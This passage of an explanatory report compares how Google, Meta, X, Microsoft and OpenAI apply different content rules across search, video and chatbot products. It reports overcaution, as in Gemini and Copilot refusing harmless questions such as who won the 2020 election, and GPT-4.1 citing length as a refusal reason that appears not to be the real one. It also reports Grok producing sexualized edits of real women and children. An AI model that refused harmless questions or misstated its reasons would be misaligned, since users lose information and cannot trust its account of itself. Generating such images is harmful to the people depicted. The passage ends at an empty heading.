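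Google's products can draw on different sources without giving different or worse answers. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems, including AI Overviews and Gemini, and found that the AI systems often covered much the same subtopics from quite different pages. Xu and colleagues found that websites cited in AI Overviews scored higher for credibility, on average, than those on the first page of ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction for questions about politicians.

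The most interesting difference for harm policy is in how the products answer controversial questions, such as whether militaries should use robots or whether governments should restrict meat. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with what amounted to a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. This is surprising because Search is the product that Google presents as a route to other people's views. The researchers didn't establish the cause. Google may have trained Gemini to be more neutral, or AI Overviews may have less room for qualifications.

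The Gemini app might behave differently from the version tested in this comparison. The researchers reached Gemini through its API, the interface for software developers, and added no instructions of their own, while the app includes whatever instructions and filters Google has put there. The comparison is also limited because the queries were mostly everyday ones about products, facts and local services, and the study didn't measure refusals.

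Answers also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary results. For questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", AI systems changed their answer within five minutes in up to 27% of cases. Common Sense Media found that 43% of identical repeated history queries to Search's AI features produced materially different responses. If a researcher asks each product a question only once and the answers differ, the difference may be only this kind of variation.

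### Videos that YouTube removed and restored

YouTube sometimes differs from Google's other products by mistake, as when it removed Geerling's tutorial on playing films at home. A few months later, it gave a much stranger reason for removing two Windows 11 tutorials.

In October 2025, YouTube removed two videos from CyberCPU Tech, a channel run by a man named Rich. One showed how to install Windows 11 without a Microsoft account, and the other showed how to install it on computers that don't meet Microsoft's hardware requirements. When Rich appealed, YouTube replied that its policy prohibits content encouraging acts that "risk serious physical harm or death", according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 videos demonstrating account and hardware requirements bypass purged from YouTube*.

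YouTube rejected the first appeal in 45 minutes and the second in five. It later restored both videos and told Rich that its "initial actions" were not the result of automation, according to It's FOSS's *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials*. It's FOSS notes that the phrase could mean the removals, the rejected appeals or both. YouTube also called the episode an opportunity to improve, but did not explain how the videos had come to be seen as a risk of death. Rich first suspected an automated system and then Microsoft, but he had no proof of either.

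Other channels had similar trouble, and YouTube's treatment of such videos was inconsistent. On 2 November it lifted a strike against a channel called Britec09, while Greg Hrutkay, who had made a video about getting further security updates for Windows 10, was still waiting, according to Low End Mac's *YouTube restores CyberCPU Tech's videos but not for Greg Hrutkay or Britec09* (2025). PC Gamer noted in *A YouTuber claims they've had two Windows 11 local account and hardware...* that other videos on getting round the hardware requirements were still on YouTube.

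Search or Gemini might well have given the same instructions that week. None of Google's grounds for removing web results covers a page about installing Windows, and PC Gamer's article recommended Rufus, a free tool for the job. But none of these outlets reported asking Gemini or checking the search results, so the episode is evidence of how YouTube enforces its rules and only weak evidence that the products differ.

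### Design, technical limits and mistakes

Google chose some of these differences. It says it withholds AI Overviews from some sensitive queries, and the hidden answers suggest that it also withholds some it has already generated. Google also chose to let parents turn off Gemini but not AI Overviews, and to let publishers opt out of Gemini without leaving Search.

Answers vary from one run to the next mostly because of technical limits. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the pages they draw on keep changing. The mismatched numbers in AI Overviews and snippets probably have a technical cause too. Google could try to check the two boxes against each other, but it would need a system that reliably tells a real conflict from two acceptable answers. Human annotators found this difficult. The three who judged consistency for Hu and colleagues reached an agreement score of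 0.74 on a sample of 100 pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The YouTube removals were mistakes, which YouTube effectively admitted by reversing them. The laxative answer was also a mistake under Google's own rule that search features must not directly facilitate serious and immediate harm.

The gap between AI Overviews and AI Mode is harder to classify. Common Sense Media calls it a design choice, arguing that AI Mode proves Google already has the safer technology. That argument is persuasive for explicit statements, which AI Overviews could handle without memory of earlier searches, but less so for cases like the mark on the knuckles. To catch those, Google would have to interpret every user's searches in light of their earlier ones, and the institute itself worries about how much session data AI Mode needs. A company could reasonably hesitate over that tradeoff, but it could also choose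 not to show AI Overviews for health symptoms at all.

### What a matched test would need

A proper comparison would put the same questions to every product on the same day, from accounts of the same age, and repeat each question enough times to separate real differences from random variation. It would cover subjects where the written rules differ, such as drugs, weapons and medical claims. It would also have to score what a person could learn from each product, because a refusal from Gemini can't otherwise be compared with a page of links from Search.

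YouTube would be the hardest of the three products to include in a comparison. A researcher who searches for a video and finds nothing can't tell whether YouTube removed it, ranked it low or never had it. Uploading test videos would solve that problem, but the researcher would have to publish harmful material and break YouTube's rules.

Limited access makes even Search hard to test. Google flagged and removed many of Common Sense Media's test accounts during the assessment. The institute partly welcomed this, because the same searches by a child should trigger some kind of alert. Google offers outside evaluators a test environment, but its products may behave differently there than they do for the public.

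## Do Meta, X, Microsoft and OpenAI also apply different rules to different products?

Meta, X, Microsoft and OpenAI, like Google, treat the same material differently across their products, but the chatbot isn't always the most cautious of them. In 2025, Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbot to write things that Facebook's rules prohibited users from posting.

### Meta's rules for users and for its chatbots

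Meta offers an assistant, Meta AI, on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with "AI characters", which are chatbots with invented personalities. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should accept when building and training the models. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

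The clearest conflict between Meta's chatbot standards and its rules for users was about race. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. They gave a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of an acceptable reply. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans "unsupported comparisons" of the inherent intellectual capacity of groups defined by such characteristics. An earlier version banned calling these groups stupid, so the standards conflicted with the policy whichever version was in force.

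A user could therefore get the paragraph from Meta AI and break Meta's rules by posting it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the published rules of 40 social media platforms and found that Meta applies its standards for posts to AI-generated content too.

The passages on children caused more outrage. Meta's standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's looks, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called these examples erroneous and said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualizing children. If so, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules for the same chatbot, and the people training it were using the wrong one. Stone also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

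In other respects, Meta held the chatbot to a stricter standard than its users. It barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice using phrases such as "I recommend". Facebook users often recommend treatments and investments to each other, and Meta intervenes only for narrower problems such as scams and dangerous health claims.

A disclaimer could make some replies acceptable but not others. Meta AI could write a false article saying that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it labelled the claim untrue. It could not produce a nude picture of Taylor Swift, even with a label, and for one such request Meta suggested that the model draw her holding an enormous fish instead.

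Meta noted in the document that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal replies. The standards are good evidence of what Meta would tolerate, but they don't show how often its chatbots wrote such things. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots produce some of this material, since producing it is different from letting a user post it.

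### What Meta changed afterwards

Meta removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters raised. The company declined to share the updated document, so outsiders can't tell whether it still contains the exception for demeaning statements.

The changes that Meta has announced since then mostly concern teenagers' access and parents' supervision:

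- **Training and access, 2025.** Meta told Fortune that it was training its models to guide teenagers to expert resources instead of discussing certain topics, and was limiting them to a select group of AI characters, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*.
- **Parental controls, October 2025.** Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters. Parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant, Fortune (2025) reported.
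- **A pause, January 2026.** Meta stopped teenagers from using AI characters worldwide while it built a version for them that would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*. The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. They all kept the assistant, as Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* notes.
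- **Alerts and topics, 2026.** In July, Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October, it let parents see the topics of their children's chats in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

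Meta thus treats its two kinds of chatbot differently. The characters carry an obvious risk of emotional attachment, which is a reason to restrict them first. But a teenager can also confide in the assistant, and parents cannot switch it off. Google's arrangement for AI Overviews is similar.

### Grok inside X and outside it

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, bought X in March 2025. X's policy on non-consensual nudity bans intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent, including images that put one person's face on another's nude body. A separate rule covers manipulated media that could deceive people and cause harm. X allows consensual pornography, including AI-generated pornography, if the user labels it. xAI's acceptable use policy barred users from depicting real people pornographically.

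From late December 2025 into January 2026, X users asked Grok in public replies to edit photographs so that the women, and sometimes children, in them appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok often did so, and its account posted the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

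X's written rules didn't clearly cover many of these pictures. A photo edited to show a woman in a bikini is neither nude nor clearly pornographic, though she may find it just as humiliating. The rules did ban sexualized images of children outright, so this gap doesn't excuse those. The rules are also written for users who make or upload images and whom X can suspend, but here the company's own model made the images and its own account published them.

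X first let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's replies, while free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked Grok in X from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

These limits did not reliably apply to Grok outside X. After the announcement, The Guardian reported that the standalone version still turned photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and that its reporters could post the videos on X. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot and found that it still often produced sexualized images, even when they told it that the subject had not consented. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

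Products with the same owner, and even the same model, therefore had different limits. The Guardian's test also shows why restricting only one product may achieve little, since anyone can make an image in the less restricted product and upload it to the other. X could have checked images again when users uploaded them. Gao and colleagues collected platforms' rules between April and June 2025 and found that ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube but not X, had rules on sharing what their own AI tools produce.

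### Bing results and Copilot refusals

Microsoft's rules look more like Google's. Its search engine, Bing, removes results for a limited set of reasons, such as child abuse imagery, intimate images shared without consent and valid legal demands. Bing lists pornography for adults who turn off its SafeSearch filter. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is meant to avoid pornography. In October 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would not build chatbots for erotica.

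Microsoft's handling of election questions is a better example, because the information was harmless. In June 2024, Wired found that Copilot would not answer when asked who had won the 2020 US presidential election. It replied that it couldn't respond to the topic and pointed the user to Bing, where the answer was easy to find. Microsoft said it was redirecting some election questions to search while it improved its tools.

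This is much the same fallback Google uses when AI Mode doesn't answer. Microsoft was presumably worried that Copilot might get an election question wrong in Microsoft's name, rather than trying to keep the result secret. The episode is more than two years old and covers one subject, so it is weak evidence of what Copilot refuses today. There appears to be no matched test of Bing and Copilot on dangerous questions, and none for Google's products either.

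Microsoft also owns LinkedIn, which runs an additional safety check when a user posts something made with LinkedIn's AI tools, according to Gao and colleagues. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, filters violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content at a default level. Customers can adjust the filters but need Microsoft's approval to switch them off. One company's product can therefore refuse a request that another's answers, even when both use the same model.

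### OpenAI's chatbot, video app and developer interface

OpenAI began with models rather than a platform for users' posts, so its rules differ mostly between ways of generating content. For example, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it allowed images of adult public figures and let them opt out. When it launched the Sora video app that September, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had opted in by recording their likeness and giving permission.

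Sora's stricter rule makes sense because a realistic video can deceive people more easily than a still picture, and because OpenAI generated and hosted users' videos and recommended them to strangers in a feed.

OpenAI sells other companies access to its models through its developer interface. Developers write their own instructions for the model and decide whether to add filters. OpenAI offers a filter called the moderation endpoint, which scores text and images for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm but doesn't answer questions. Developers can block flagged content, send it to a human reviewer or ignore the result.

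In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues tested this endpoint and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages between July and September 2025. The pages covered 421 topics, and the researchers chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone should rarely trigger a filter. They submitted each page directly to the endpoint and asked the two models to repeat it.

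| System | What the researchers counted | Rate | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | Pages it flagged | 2.4% | Violence accounted for 81.5% of flags |
| GPT-4.1 | Explicit refusals to repeat the page | 3.9% | Length accounted for 69.8% of refusals |
| GPT-5 | Explicit refusals and safety error messages | 1.2% | Length accounted for 5.2% of refusals |

Without the refusals that cited length, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both had refusal rates a little over 1%, so GPT-4.1's overall rate, more than three times GPT-5's, doesn't mean it was that much stricter about harm. But the models' stated reasons may not be the real ones. GPT-4.1 cited length when refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

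The endpoint's figure measures the flagging of existing text, not a model's refusal to produce text on request. The endpoint flagged material about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died, as well as pages about police dramas. Such flags may be reasonable if the filter is meant to detect any mention of violence, but a developer who blocked everything it flagged would lose a lot of history and news.

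GPT-5's low refusal rate also leaves out softer refusals, in which a model summarized the page, cut parts of it or stopped partway through. Dai and colleagues examined these separately. OpenAI has moved its newer models from flat refusals towards partial answers, so some of the fall from 3.9% to 1.2% may reflect a change in how the models decline.

The researchers couldn't query ChatGPT automatically, so none of the three figures is a refusal rate for ChatGPT. They estimated its behaviour by counting a page as blocked if either the endpoint or the model rejected it. Based on earlier research, they assumed that ChatGPT hides everything the endpoint flags.

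The study is more useful for showing that refusal rates can change in one OpenAI system and not in others. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such increase. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the increase came from about four pages. But some of GPT-4.1's refusals were consistent. When the researchers asked it 100 times to repeat the page "Abortion", it explicitly refused 88 times and avoided the task in some other way 12 times.

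### Attempts at a single rulebook

Meta and OpenAI have both tried to apply common rules across their products. Meta's attempt came after an embarrassing case at the Oversight Board, which Meta (then Facebook) set up to review its content decisions.

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed women's nipples. An automated classifier removed it. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that Facebook's Community Standards allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness. Instagram's shorter Community Guidelines did not list that exception, though they allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding.

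Facebook told the Board that its Community Standards also applied on Instagram, so the post had been acceptable all along. But Facebook had told the user that the post broke Instagram's guidelines, and users could not tell from either rulebook which one took precedence. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the Board overturned the removal in January 2021. The Board recommended that Facebook add the exception to Instagram's guidelines and make clear that the Community Standards take precedence when the two conflict.

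The classifier removed the post because it failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image, not because the rulebooks conflicted. It would presumably have made the same mistake under a single rulebook. But the conflict made the removal look correct, so a user who checked Instagram's guidelines would have found no grounds for an appeal. Facebook restored the post only in December, after the awareness campaign had ended.

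Meta has since merged the two rulebooks, and its Community Standards now cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but the old mistake has recurred. Meta acknowledged in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it had wrongly removed fifteen breast cancer posts from Facebook and Instagram.

The merger also covered only part of what Meta does. Its *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers add restrictions to the common standard, such as a ban on slurs even where users may post them. The chatbot standards were a separate document, which is how Meta could have one rule on racial comparisons for three social networks and a contrary rule for its assistant.

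OpenAI, by contrast, described its usage policies of October 2025 as a universal set for all its products and services. Earlier versions combined general rules with extra ones for particular services. For example, people could not build and share custom versions of ChatGPT intended mainly for romantic companionship.

The new policies gave OpenAI's customers one set of rules for using its products, but did not make the products behave alike. The policies prohibit using OpenAI's services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, and some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, quickly replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

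OpenAI had common policies, but Sora still had its own rule on public figures, and developers could choose their own filters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also refused different things despite those policies, because a model learns when to refuse mostly through training.

### Stricter in some cases, looser in others

Microsoft's and Meta's chatbots were in some cases stricter than their older products, just as Gemini's written rules are stricter than those for Google's web results. Copilot declined to name the winner of an election, though Bing would readily show it, and Meta AI could not recommend a treatment that any Facebook user could recommend. However, Meta's standards let its chatbot write things about race that users could not post. Grok was looser in practice than X's rules for users, and its worst images also broke the company's written rules.

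A general reluctance among companies to make statements of their own would explain Copilot and Gemini, but not Meta's exception for demeaning statements or Grok's pictures. Carelessness with new products might explain Grok, but it can't explain a chatbot restricted too tightly to name a president. Any explanation of why the rules differ has to cover both the overly cautious products and the permissive ones.

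## How did the rules come to differ?

Google wrote its rules for YouTube, Search and Gemini years apart and in response to different problems. It expanded YouTube's rules after advertisers left, after mass shootings and during a pandemic. Most of the problems with Search came from what Google added to its lists of links, so most of the new rules for Search covered those additions. Gemini was less than a year old, and still called Bard, when Google decided to limit what it could say about elections.

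### YouTube after the advertisers left

In February 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were appearing on extremist YouTube videos. Because YouTube shares advertising revenue with uploaders, the brands could be paying the people who made those videos. The British government and the Guardian suspended their advertising in March, and large American companies, including AT&T and Verizon, soon did the same.

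YouTube began by changing its rules on advertising. It gave advertisers more control over where their ads ran, and from April 2017 a channel needed 10,000 views before it could earn money from ads. In January 2018, YouTube raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Google never needed a rule like this for Search, because it doesn't pay websites for appearing in the results.

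YouTube introduced two of its gun rules after mass shootings. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. YouTube then banned videos showing how to fit them. About a month after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, it banned videos that sell guns or show how to make them. In June 2024, it also banned videos showing how to remove certain safety devices.

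The origin of the hacking rule is less clear. By 2019, YouTube's list of banned content included instructional hacking. Many people who teach computer security seem to have learned of the rule only that July, when YouTube removed a video by a teacher named Kody Kinzie. YouTube restored the video after complaints and called the removal a mistake, much as it later did with Geerling's tutorial.

YouTube at first dealt with false medical claims mainly by recommending them less. It began removing false claims about COVID-19 under a dedicated rule in May 2020, extended removal to false claims about all approved vaccines in September 2021 and combined its medical rules into a general policy in 2023. The pandemic probably made a removal rule seem workable, because health authorities were issuing detailed guidance that moderators could check a video against.

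YouTube has since dropped some of these rules:

- **June 2023.** It stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election or earlier ones. YouTube's reasoning was that removals might curtail political speech without doing much to reduce the risk of violence.
- **December 2024.** It retired its last separate COVID-19 rules. That month it also told moderators to leave up some videos of public interest if no more than half of the content broke the rules, up from a quarter, as the New York Times later reported.
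- **September 2025.** Its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that people banned under the retired COVID-19 and election rules would get a chance to return.

YouTube still bans content that could disrupt a vote. According to Google's *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, this includes voter suppression, false claims about candidates' eligibility and incitement to interfere with an election. Campaign speeches and parliamentary proceedings may qualify for the context exception.

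### Why Google removed a suggestion but kept the page

In December 2016, the Guardian reported that Google was suggesting "evil" to people who had typed "are jews", and that a neo-Nazi page was the top result when someone searched whether the Holocaust happened. Google removed the suggestion but left the page in its index, and changed its ranking system so that better pages would appear above it.

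Removing a search suggestion does little harm, since the user didn't ask for it and can still type the words. Removing a page from search results does more harm, because a historian or a journalist may want to read it. Also, once Google starts judging the claims on other people's pages, it has no obvious place to stop. Google can take the milder step of ranking a page lower. YouTube could only partly rely on this approach, since it still hosts the videos it ranks low.

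So Google kept adding rules for its search features. In 2017, it published its reasons for removing search suggestions and made it easier for users to report bad ones. Before the 2020 US election, it began removing suggestions that people could read as claims for or against a candidate. Google expanded its grounds for removing web results much more slowly, and mostly to protect individuals. It added explicit images shared without consent in 2015 and made it easier to remove phone numbers and home addresses in 2022. In these cases the search engine itself causes some of the harm, because a stranger who knows only a person's name can use it to find the pictures or home address.

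Model-written answers embarrassed Google in a new way. In the spring of 2024, its AI Overviews included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Google blamed rare or malicious queries, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024).

### Gemini and elections

Google announced the first election limits in a December 2023 post, *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections*. "Out of an abundance of caution", it would restrict which election questions Bard and the Search Generative Experience (the experiment that became AI Overviews) answered.

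Field reports in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* that the limits were in force in the United States and India by March 2024. TechCentral quotes Gemini's standard reply, which said it was "still learning how to answer this question" and that the user could try Google Search for now. Google was therefore sending people from its strictest product to its most permissive one for the same information.

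The limits reached well beyond elections. Gemini gave Fox News the standard reply to "Tell me about Joe Biden", "Tell me about Donald Trump" and a question about the difference between the Republican and Democratic parties. 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reports that Gemini would say where Israel was but not where Palestine was. In *We Tested AI Censorship*, Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots in 2024. Gemini declined ten of them. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each declined the same three, and Grok declined none. The test was small and the prompts were chosen to be awkward, but the gap between Gemini and the others is hard to dismiss.

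Some outsiders wanted the refusals. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that supports democratic institutions, found in April 2024 that Gemini gave the least accurate and usable election information of the chatbots it tested. Google then tightened the limits, and in the next test Gemini refused every question about the electoral process in every language. The group called this responsible because no information was better than wrong information, Euronews reported. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), an audit from that July, found that Gemini moderated election prompts with 98% consistency, compared with 50% for Microsoft's Copilot. The web version of ChatGPT had no extra election limits. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) had to drop Gemini from its analysis of the European elections because the chatbot answered so few questions.

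In August 2024, Google extended the limits to AI Overviews, image generation in Gemini, customised versions of Gemini called Gems, and AI-generated summaries of YouTube live chats. Google said it did this because users depend on it for current information about candidates, voting and results, and because the technology can make mistakes "as it learns or as news breaks".

Gemini's limits stayed in place after the election. NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025) reports that on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Gemini would not give the time or place of the ceremony. NewsBusters belongs to a conservative pressure group that wants to show bias at Google, but Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) describes the same behaviour from two months later. In that test, Gemini would not name the president of the United States or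 of Germany, while ChatGPT answered every political question.

Filters around the model seem to have imposed many of the chatbot's limits. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Gemini's public interface refused questions about political figures more often than other systems did, and attributes the difference to Gemini's safety filters. Many of the refusals were error messages, which a filter can return regardless of what the model would have written. That would help explain why the limits were so broad, since a filter that reacts to a politician's name would block a biography as well as a rumour about last night's vote.

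### What changed in 2026, and what Gemini still declines

Google doesn't seem to have announced when it lifted the general limits. By June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode were answering election questions, while ordinary Search still showed no AI content for them, according to a quick test by Bernard in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

The announcement of 9 September 2026 therefore added official data to a chatbot that had already started answering election questions. Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) promised polling places, registration deadlines and live results from the Associated Press in Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. The nonprofit Democracy Works supplies some of the data. Its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), published the same day, said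 the information would come to the Gemini app "soon", after Search.

Gemini still does not take sides in elections. Evertune, a company that studies how AI models describe brands, found before the midterms that Gemini, AI Mode, AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity would not endorse a candidate, predict a winner or advise on how to win an election. Evertune has a commercial interest in such tests, but the result fits Google's stated aim of offering a range of perspectives when someone asks for an opinion. It also fits Google's July 2024 guidelines, under which Gemini should refer users to Search if they ask whom to vote for. Google said in September 2026 that it was also adding protections against misleading election images.

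Not every chatbot follows that rule. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Anthropic's Claude for strategic voting options, and Claude recommended the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

### The question AI Mode wouldn't answer

*Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026, six days before the midterms, AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election. It referred Katz to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission instead. The Gemini app named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals. AI Mode did name Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections.

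Google called its AI's failure to say who won the 2020 election a "technical gap". Its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records, but neither check covered the 2020 election or the 2022 Senate races. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) confirmed that by the next day AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner.

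Search is usually more forthcoming than Google's chatbot, but here the chatbot was the more forthcoming of the two. The case also resembled the mistake Copilot had made two years earlier, though Microsoft had withheld the answer on purpose.

### Withheld answers about a president's health

A year earlier, Google's AI features had treated questions about presidents differently in a way that Google did not repair so quickly or explain so fully. Gülen (2025), in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries*, compared several searches:

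| Search | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does Trump show signs of dementia? | None | Ten links, no written answer |
| The same question about Biden | None | Written answer: public information can't settle it |
| Biden and Alzheimer's disease | Written answer: no diagnosis or public proof | Not reported |
| Obama and dementia | Written answer: no public evidence | Written answer, similar |

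Neither the question about Trump nor the matching one about Biden produced an AI Overview, so the difference was smaller than the headlines suggested. The gap was clearest in AI Mode, where several searches about Trump and dementia, Alzheimer's or senility returned only links.

Google does not appear to have explained publicly why Trump's name led to a different result. It might have wanted to avoid speculation about the health of a sitting president. That would be a defensible rule if it applied to every leader in office. Gülen compared Trump only with two former presidents, so we can't tell from his results whether Google was following such a rule or treating Trump differently from other leaders. The same searches about the leaders of Britain, France or India would have helped to settle this.

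### How much did advertisers matter?

Pressure from advertisers is a very good explanation for YouTube's rules on earning money. YouTube had hosted extremist videos for years, but it changed its advertising rules within weeks of brands pulling their ads. If the company had been acting only on principle, it would presumably have objected to paying extremists sooner.

The case that advertisers influenced the rules is weaker for YouTube's bans. The gun rules followed shootings and apply even to videos without ads. YouTube may have worried that advertisers would leave again, but showing that would require internal messages or a ban that appeared only after an advertiser complained.

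Advertising can't explain the gap between Search and Gemini. Search earns more advertising money than any other Google product and has the loosest rules, while the Gemini app had no ads in 2024 yet refused to say who Joe Biden was. Search advertisers pay to appear beside a query, and none of that money goes to the sites in the ordinary results, so a vile page among those results is less of a problem for the brand.

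### Separate teams and rulebooks

Some differences may exist only because different people wrote the rules. The best sign would be two products that do the same job differently for no reason that anyone defends. AI Mode and the Gemini app nearly fit that description in October 2026. Both write answers with Google's models, and Google treated the discrepancy over Biden as a fault. Facebook and Instagram's conflicting rules on breast cancer pictures were a clearer example, because the Oversight Board documented the conflict.

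The election limits of August 2024 are evidence against this explanation. Google applied the same restriction to model-written material in Gemini, Search and YouTube, but did not apply it to YouTube's videos or Search's links. The restriction depended on whether Google was writing the material or only hosting or linking to it, and it applied across teams. Google can evidently coordinate its products when it considers a subject important enough, so the difference between Gemini and Search on elections was deliberate.

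### Reliability and what users expect

Google said it imposed the election limits because its models make mistakes. That reason is principled and had some basis, since chatbots got election facts wrong in 2024 and still do. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of the answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated.

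But a policy based on reliability would have focused on facts that change, unlike the location of Gaza. It would also have covered other subjects where wrong answers do damage. The Decoder asked in 2024 why Google was so careful about elections when its AI Overviews had been answering medical questions. Google also didn't withhold AI Overviews from political questions everywhere. In a study of a Swiss referendum campaign, 43% of Google queries produced one, according to Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*. The model was no more reliable in Switzerland, though Google may have treated a referendum on policy differently from a contest between candidates.

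User expectations could justify some of the extra caution with the chatbot. People may take a single fluent answer as settled but compare sources when they see a list of links. An experiment could test this by showing people the same false sentence in a chatbot's reply and in a search result and measuring how many believed it in each case. Google cited no such research when it extended the limits in August 2024.

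### Political pressure

Political pressure on YouTube from both parties is well documented. In its September 2025 letter to Congress, Alphabet wrote that Biden administration officials had pressed it over COVID-19 videos that broke no rules, but maintained that it had made its own decisions. The letter was also a response to pressure, since it went to a Republican-led committee that had subpoenaed Alphabet. Six days later, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his channel.

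YouTube dropped its rule on false claims about the 2020 election in June 2023, when Biden was in office, so a wish to please a new president cannot fully explain why it relaxed its rules. The changes of December 2024 came a month after Trump won. That timing suggests a connection, but the pandemic emergency had also ended by then.

Regulators may have influenced Gemini's limits too. In the description of its data, AI Forensics attributes the election refusals at Google and Microsoft to its own investigations and a request for information from the European Commission. The Commission sent that request in March 2024, three months after Google announced its limits, so the request can't have been the original cause, but it may have encouraged Google to apply the limits more widely in Europe. Just as Google was introducing the limits in India, the government there asked companies to seek approval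 before releasing unreliable AI tools.

The silence about Biden's victory is harder to judge. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, notes that Google had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and that reporters who connected through other countries got direct answers. She concludes that nobody outside Google can tell whether the cause was a glitch or a decision. A glitch still seems more likely, because the failure also affected Senate races and a company trying to please Trump is unlikely to have left the answer in the Gemini app. A faulty check that ran only for American users would explain why the answers differed between countries, but Google hasn't confirmed that it ran one.

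Political pressure is a plausible but unproven explanation for how Google handled the dementia searches. YouTube settled with Trump two days before Gülen's article appeared, but the timing shows only that Google had a motive.

### Speaking in Google's own voice

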